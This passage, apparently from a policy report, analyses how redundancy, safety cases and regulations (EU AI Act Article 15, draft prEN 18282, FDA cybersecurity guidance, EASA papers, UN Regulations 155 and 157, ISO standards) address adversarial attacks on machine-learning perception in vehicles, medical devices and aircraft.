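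The checker can also make mistakes, either by stopping the car unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and these have very different consequences. Four recorded failures might be four unnecessary stops or four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that when records omit the kind of mistake, even an attempt to use them cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The kind of mistake can also be hard to identify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

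*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a way to adjust the perception system's output so that the controller keeps the vehicle within safe limits, such as near the centre of a lane. The method relies on a "perception contract", which bounds the perception error. The resulting safety guarantee can cover an attack only if the error it causes stays within that bound.

Narrowing the operational design domain helps against attacks if it limits attackers' access or the harm they can cause. Fewer strangers can place adversarial stickers in view of a shuttle in a fenced port, and a shuttle that travels at 15 mph needs less distance to stop. Excluding fog and snow reduces only accidental errors.

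Human review suits slow decisions. A radiologist can take several minutes over a scan, while a driver may have two seconds to notice that a car is not braking. The reviewer also has to form an independent opinion. AMLAS warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For example, a doctor who sees the software's diagnosis first may simply agree with it.

Detecting attacks is useful only if the system has a safe response. A diagnostic aid can send a suspicious scan to a doctor, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. A landing aid can switch itself off and let the pilots rely on their instruments. A car on a motorway has no response this harmless, because sudden braking is dangerous and ignoring the alarm defeats its purpose. HiCert's frequent false alarms might therefore be tolerable in a clinic with enough doctors but not in a car.

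### When redundancy fails

Redundancy means using several channels to do the same job, such as two detectors or a camera and a radar. If two channels each miss one stop sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same sign only once in a million. Under the same assumption, less testing would be needed. Showing a rate of one in a million directly takes about 3 million tests without a failure, while Gottschalk and colleagues' method would require about 3,700 for each channel.

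If the errors are correlated, the probability that both channels fail is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where ρ is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different designs and different training data, and still found a correlation of about 0.6. At that level, both channels would miss about one sign in 1,700. The second channel would have reduced the failure rate by less than half, when independence promised a factor of 1,000.

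Those experiments used small image datasets, so the figure may not apply to cars. Training networks to make different mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them data from different simulated sensors worked better, though not well enough to achieve the full reduction in testing.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for separate sensors. Checking a car's safety would take more than a billion hours of driving without further assumptions, but far less if the sensors' errors are approximately independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while cameras handle those objects better but do worse in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but cameras tend to miss objects and LiDAR tends to report ones that are not there.

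This reasoning is plausible for weather, but an attacker looks for the cases in which both sensors fail. Cao and colleagues did this with objects that fooled camera and LiDAR together. Even a very low rate of joint failure in ordinary driving does not show that such an object is hard to make.

Several networks that look at the same camera image are more likely to share a weakness. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models, how well an attack transfers depends on how similar the models are, and finds the same pattern on small datasets. Gao and colleagues combined three different networks and report that the combination withstood FGSM and PGD better than single networks. But an attacker who knows about the combination can compute one pattern against all three, as Goodfellow and colleagues did against twelve networks.

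The voting rule also matters. Suppose two networks each give "stop" a probability of 0.6 and "speed limit 80" a probability of 0.3, while an attack makes a third give them 0.01 and 0.98. A majority vote returns "stop". Adding the probabilities gives 1.21 for "stop" and 1.58 for "speed limit 80", so one very confident network overrides the other two. Gao and colleagues prefer a weighted sum because it uses more information, but that information includes the false confidence that attacks often produce.

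Using two channels to detect stop signs involves a trade-off between missed signs and false ones. If a car stops whenever either channel reports a stop sign, an attacker has to fool both to hide a sign but only one to fake a sign. Requiring both channels to agree reverses this. A safety case can count the second channel as protection against both attacks only if the car responds safely when the channels disagree, for example by slowing down gently.

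Even without an attack, channels can fail together because of something they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed data that corrupts perception before the software combines the sensor readings. A calibration error can make the system put objects in the wrong place even though each sensor seems to work. The safety case should also treat a shared clock, power supply or training set as a possible cause of joint failure.

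A map is a good second channel for stop signs because a sticker on the sign cannot change it. It mostly fails for other reasons, such as roadworks and late updates. But one map may serve a whole fleet, so an intruder who alters it could affect every car at once. The operator therefore has to protect the map with ordinary computer security, and the safety case needs evidence for that protection too.

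## What regulators require in cars, aircraft, medical devices and machines

The operator of the driverless shuttles could test its detector with stickers and check all 400 stop signs with the detector's output deleted, but whether it must do so depends on the law. Some official texts now mention adversarial examples, but the binding ones don't specify how much protection is required. The European Union's main provision does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

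### Two paragraphs of Article 15

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main product requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as education or law enforcement (Annex III), or because it is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I).

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical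 measures must address "where appropriate".

Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act as using "robustness" for resistance to unintentional disturbances and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI also counted resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved resistance to attack under cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act, but one of the Act's introductory recitals still uses the older meaning of robustness.

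Paragraph 4 applies if a child puts a cartoon sticker on a stop sign and a detector happens to miss the sign, while paragraph 5 applies if someone computed the sticker to cause that miss. Nolte and colleagues think the duty in paragraph 4 is slightly stricter, because "as resilient as possible" is a higher standard than "resilient". They suggest that manufacturers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. This is true of software faults but not of all accidental causes, since carmakers can't control fog any more than they can control vandals.

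The split also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cyber threats to include unintentional ones. The AI Act accepts a certificate under that law as proof of cybersecurity, as far as the certificate covers Article 15's requirements. "Cybersecurity" therefore has a broader meaning in the certificate than in Article 15.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may leave another gap. In the medical fraud scenarios, the attacker is a clinic or an insurer authorised to use the software. The general duty in paragraph 5 does not obviously cover a clinic that alters its own images, although the later list of attacks includes adversarial examples without specifying who makes them.

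Paragraph 5 separates "AI specific vulnerabilities" from other weaknesses but does not define the term. Nolte and colleagues propose counting a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear if hand-written rules replaced the AI model. A sticker computed from a detector's gradients would probably count. The striped patterns that mislead stereo cameras would not, because they also fooled standard matching algorithms that involve no machine learning. A manufacturer that worked through only the list of AI-specific attacks could therefore overlook a pattern that makes a vehicle brake for no reason.

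### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget, and it doesn't list attacks to test. According to Nolte and colleagues, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Other parts of the Act allow some risk to remain if it is acceptable, and require manufacturers to balance the requirements against each other. Nolte and colleagues regard this flexibility as a recognition that nobody can anticipate every attack or guarantee complete protection.

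Accuracy and robustness can conflict. The networks that resist attacks best make more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks do. Both kinds could be considered state of the art, and Article 15 does not specify which would be appropriate in a product.

A manufacturer could also pick whichever measure of robustness makes its product look best, which Nolte and colleagues call "robustness hacking". They note that researchers often measure robustness by the drop in accuracy between normal and altered images. The most robust ImageNet network on the public leaderboard drops 16.7 percentage points, from 78.8 to 62.1 percent. A poor network that drops only 5 points, from 50 to 45 percent, would look more robust by this measure, even though it gets more images wrong in both conditions.

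It is also unclear what a manufacturer has to test. The Act regulates systems, while most research on attacks concerns models. Nolte and colleagues argue that the manufacturer should assess each component separately and then combine the results. Simply adding up the scores would be a mistake, because components can make each other's errors worse, as when a tracker prolongs a detector's brief error.

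Paragraph 4 of the article allows manufacturers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 does not mention redundancy, but it calls for measures to respond to and control attacks. A map that makes a shuttle stop when a sticker has hidden the sign should qualify as such a measure. Paragraph 5 is less certain to cover drills or a team that removes stickers, because only paragraph 4 explicitly requires organisational measures.

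### The draft European standard

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for standards under the AI Act by April 2025, but the one on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached public consultation only in May 2026. It is currently scheduled for publication on 12 January 2027 and is not yet harmonised.

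The draft fills several of the gaps in paragraph 5. It covers organisational as well as technical measures. One section covers preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Another, on adversarial testing, covers identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. A manufacturer would therefore have to consider its threat model, which Article 15 does not mention.

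The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. FGSM fits this definition well. Patches fit better under the draft's broader term "model evasion", which covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. A manufacturer that tested only small changes would be following the narrower definition and would miss patches, which an attacker can print.

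The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, and its stated aim is to give objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. But where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a manufacturer may use another measure and justify the choice in its documents, so two manufacturers could follow the same standard and end up with quite different levels of protection. CEN-CENELEC also state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

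### Later dates and a narrower definition

The EU postponed the high-risk requirements partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to a company selling X-ray-reading software in Europe until August 2028.

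If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If retraining a network to resist attacks counted as a significant design change, the company would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, which could discourage it from improving security.

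The amendment also changes the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control do not qualify, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still does.

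Suppose a factory uses three cameras. One stops a saw when a hand comes near, so it is a safety component. Another sorts planks by colour and is not a safety component. The third guides a transport robot, and the manufacturer describes its purpose as efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a failure could send the robot into a worker. This exception matters because manufacturers could otherwise avoid the classification by describing a system's purpose differently. The law does not specify whether a camera "fails" when it works as built but a poster fools it. Since the law names adversarial examples, excluding that case would be strange.

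Another change lets manufacturers demonstrate the cybersecurity of some products through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on connected products. That act largely excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, so the new route will be of little use for most of the products discussed here.

### Why cars and aircraft are treated differently

Article 15 of the AI Act applies directly to AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. It does not apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft, which are in Section B. These industries already had authorities that approve each design before it can be sold, and a second approval system would have overlapped with the first. For Section B products, the Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under each industry's own law.

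A carmaker or aircraft manufacturer therefore cannot breach Article 15. It has to follow the vehicle or aviation rules, and the Commission must take Article 15 "into account" when writing them, which leaves it considerable freedom. The 2026 amendment extends this duty to seven articles of the aviation law, a change the European Union describes as a technical correction.

The amendment also moves machinery from Section A to Section B, but it gives the Commission a firmer instruction. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law, and these must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act. A finished version of prEN 18282 could therefore matter for a factory robot, even though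 Article 15 no longer applies directly to the robot.

Member states may also let companies test Section B products in real conditions to check whether they meet the AI Act's requirements. A carmaker could use such a trial to find out how printed patterns affect its sign reader on a road, which the published tests in a parking structure could not fully show.

### Medical devices in the United States

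The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces one binding requirement that bears on attacks, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and has issued two sets of relevant recommendations. Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets this broadly to include devices that can connect unintentionally, so most software that analyses scans on a hospital network probably qualifies.

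A company applying to sell such a device must have a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after release, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and supply a list of the device's software components. Section 524B does not mention adversarial examples or set a level of resistance to them.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how companies can meet this duty. It is guidance, so a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. It replaced a June 2025 version, and the changes included aligning it with new quality-management rules, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

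The guidance recommends evidence that the device's protections work against the threats the company has identified. This includes penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break in. Reports should state how independent the testers were, how long they worked and what they found. The guidance also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or unexpected inputs. The section on testing does not mention adversarial examples.

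Fuzz testing is unlikely to find adversarial images. It is mainly meant to reveal crashes and similar faults, but an adversarial X-ray is a valid image file that the software processes normally. Randomly changing the pixels would not help much either. Penetration testing could reveal the weakness, but only if the testers treat the model as a target and know how to attack it.

A company may decide not to fix an ordinary defect because it is unlikely to matter. In its guidance, the FDA warns that a security weakness someone can exploit may still need fixing, because it could cause greater and different harm. The same reasoning applies to a rare input that fools a classifier.

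A separate FDA draft from January 2025, on devices that use AI, does address attacks on models, including "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to cause incorrect classifications. It recommends at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, and an explanation of why the tests suit the risks to the model. It also suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. Companies that use adversarial training should explain how they manage any loss of accuracy.

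These suggestions are sensible, but the cybersecurity section leaves the choice of attack, perturbation budget and minimum accuracy under attack to the company. A network trained with FGSM could count as adversarially trained and still fail almost completely under PGD. Input checks would catch a damaged file but could miss an image with every pixel changed by a few grey levels, unless they were designed to detect such changes.

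The draft's advice on clinical testing may be more useful for testing the whole system. The FDA recommends studies that compare doctors' performance with and without software that helps them interpret images. A company could include attacked images in such a study to see how often doctors notice the software's mistakes. The draft does not ask for this, but it recommends testing robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the input, where appropriate.

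The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that had just begun. Even the final version would be a recommendation, so section 524B would remain the only binding text of the three.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its approach in concept papers, which give companies early, non-binding guidance. The second issue of its machine-learning guidance, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Robustness comes under model development, where the company has to check that the trained model is stable when inputs change slightly and copes with adverse conditions, including unusual cases at the edge of its operational design domain. Information security is a separate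 subject, under which the company identifies threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety, such as evasion attacks and poisoned training data.

This is close to the AI Act's division between accidents and attacks, and it carries the same risk that two teams will each test only half of the problem. Both teams need to know how a runway detector responds to small input changes. But the robustness team might test only with random noise while the security team focuses on protecting the aircraft's computers, and then nobody would search for the image that causes the worst error.

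EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI and suggests ways of meeting them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. An NPA is a consultation document and is not binding. The suggested ways of complying would remain optional after adoption, because a company can propose an alternative that achieves the same result.

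The industry is also writing a standard, known as ED-324 at the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 at its American partner SAE, meant to give companies and authorities an agreed process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in late 2025. The process could make the evidence for a landing aid easier to compare, but following it would not prove that the model resists attack.

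Guidance for large aeroplanes sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support that figure for accidental failures with failure rates and independent backups, but they have no such basis for estimating the risk from an adversarial pattern that someone might lay out beneath an approach path.

Existing security rules may not cover that pattern either. They require large aeroplanes to be protected from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". EASA's guidance uses this term for interference with information and aircraft systems, but not for physical attacks. Altering stored runway images would clearly count. A pattern painted on a warehouse roof is harder to classify, because it is a physical object that affects only the software.

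### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It applies in countries that have adopted it and has covered all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity across the company. For each type of vehicle, it must also assess the risks, put protections in place and test that they work. An approval authority checks the evidence before the vehicle can go on sale.

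Regulation 155 lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects as a threat, and gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not name adversarial examples, but a computed sticker similarly makes a working sensor deliver misleading information. An attacker can put the sticker on a public sign, without the access to the car that the magnet requires. A carmaker should therefore probably include stickers in its risk assessment, though it could argue that the regulation was written with other attacks in mind.

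UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane under set conditions. Its numerical requirements include a detection range of at least 46 metres ahead for systems that operate at up to 60 km/h. The track tests cover situations such as a blocked lane or another car cutting in. For protection against attacks, the regulation refers to Regulation 155. A car could therefore pass every driving test without encountering an adversarial pattern.

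The UN's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles rely on a safety case rather than only on a fixed set of driving tests. This suits the problem better because a manufacturer can argue that the car stops even when its detector fails. It also gives assessors more responsibility, since they have to notice if a claim about stop signs rests only on tests with ordinary signs.

Carmakers use voluntary ISO standards to produce much of this evidence. ISO 21448 covers situations that a correctly working system cannot handle. Under it, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and shows that the remaining risk meets them. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers snow hiding a sign but not an adversarial sticker placed on one.

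Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which describes how to analyse threats throughout a vehicle's life but does not prescribe particular protections or deal specifically with adversarial examples. Carmakers rate how feasible each attack is, for instance by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the vehicle it requires. A sticker might get a low feasibility rating at first because computing it takes skill and access to the detector. Once someone publishes a pattern that works, an attacker needs only a printer. The rating can then be wrong even though the car hasn't changed, and a carmaker that checks it only before launch would miss this.

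ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards to AI in vehicles. It describes how to derive safety requirements for an AI component and build an argument that it meets them. This could help connect attack test results to the safety of the whole car. Like the other two standards, it binds a company only if a law or contract requires it.

### Numbers for driving, but not for attacks

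The table compares the main texts. The fourth column concerns only numerical limits for resistance to adversarial inputs.

| Text | Names adversarial inputs? | Evidence it asks for | Number for attacks? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, under cybersecurity | Technical measures suited to the risks | No | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly for cars, aircraft or machinery |
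| Draft standard prEN 18282 | Yes | Analysis of threats and adversarial testing | Has a clause on acceptance criteria | No |
| US section 524B | No | Plans, secure development processes and a list of software components | No | Yes |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Not in its section on testing | Tests of protections, including fuzz and penetration tests | None in its section on testing | No |
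| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Yes, as model evasion | Fuzz and penetration tests, with reasons why they suit the model | None in its section on cybersecurity | No |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Yes, as a security threat | Checks of stability and robustness, and a security risk assessment | No | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | No, but it covers manipulated sensor information | Certified management system, risk assessment and tests | No | Yes, where adopted |
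| UN Regulation 157 | No | Driving tests and compliance with Regulation 155 | No, only for driving performance | Yes, where adopted |
| ISO 21448 | No, it excludes cybersecurity | Tests against the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria | No | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Threat analysis and risk assessment | No | No |

Most of the texts that name adversarial inputs are drafts or guidance. The binding rules already in force use more general terms, which can cover attacks that nobody had thought of when the rules were written. But a manufacturer that has never considered printed patterns could meet these rules without testing any.

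A legal minimum for robust accuracy would be easy to check but could do harm. Suppose a regulator required road-sign classifiers to get 60 percent of images right under AutoAttack with a budget of 4. Manufacturers would train for that test, which might increase errors on ordinary signs, and the result would provide no evidence about resistance to stickers. The threshold would also need revising whenever someone found a stronger attack. Requiring certified robustness would avoid those revisions, but only for the changes the certificate covers.

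Leaving everything to the manufacturer's judgement can also make assessments inconsistent. Without a common minimum, one assessor might accept an afternoon of FGSM tests while another demands months of work by an outside team. Regulators could reduce this inconsistency without choosing an accuracy figure by requiring every manufacturer to state its threat model, test printed patterns as well as small pixel changes, and give the testers full access to the model. For a vehicle, they could also require a test in which the detector misses the sign completely, with a numerical limit on how far past the stop line the car may travel.
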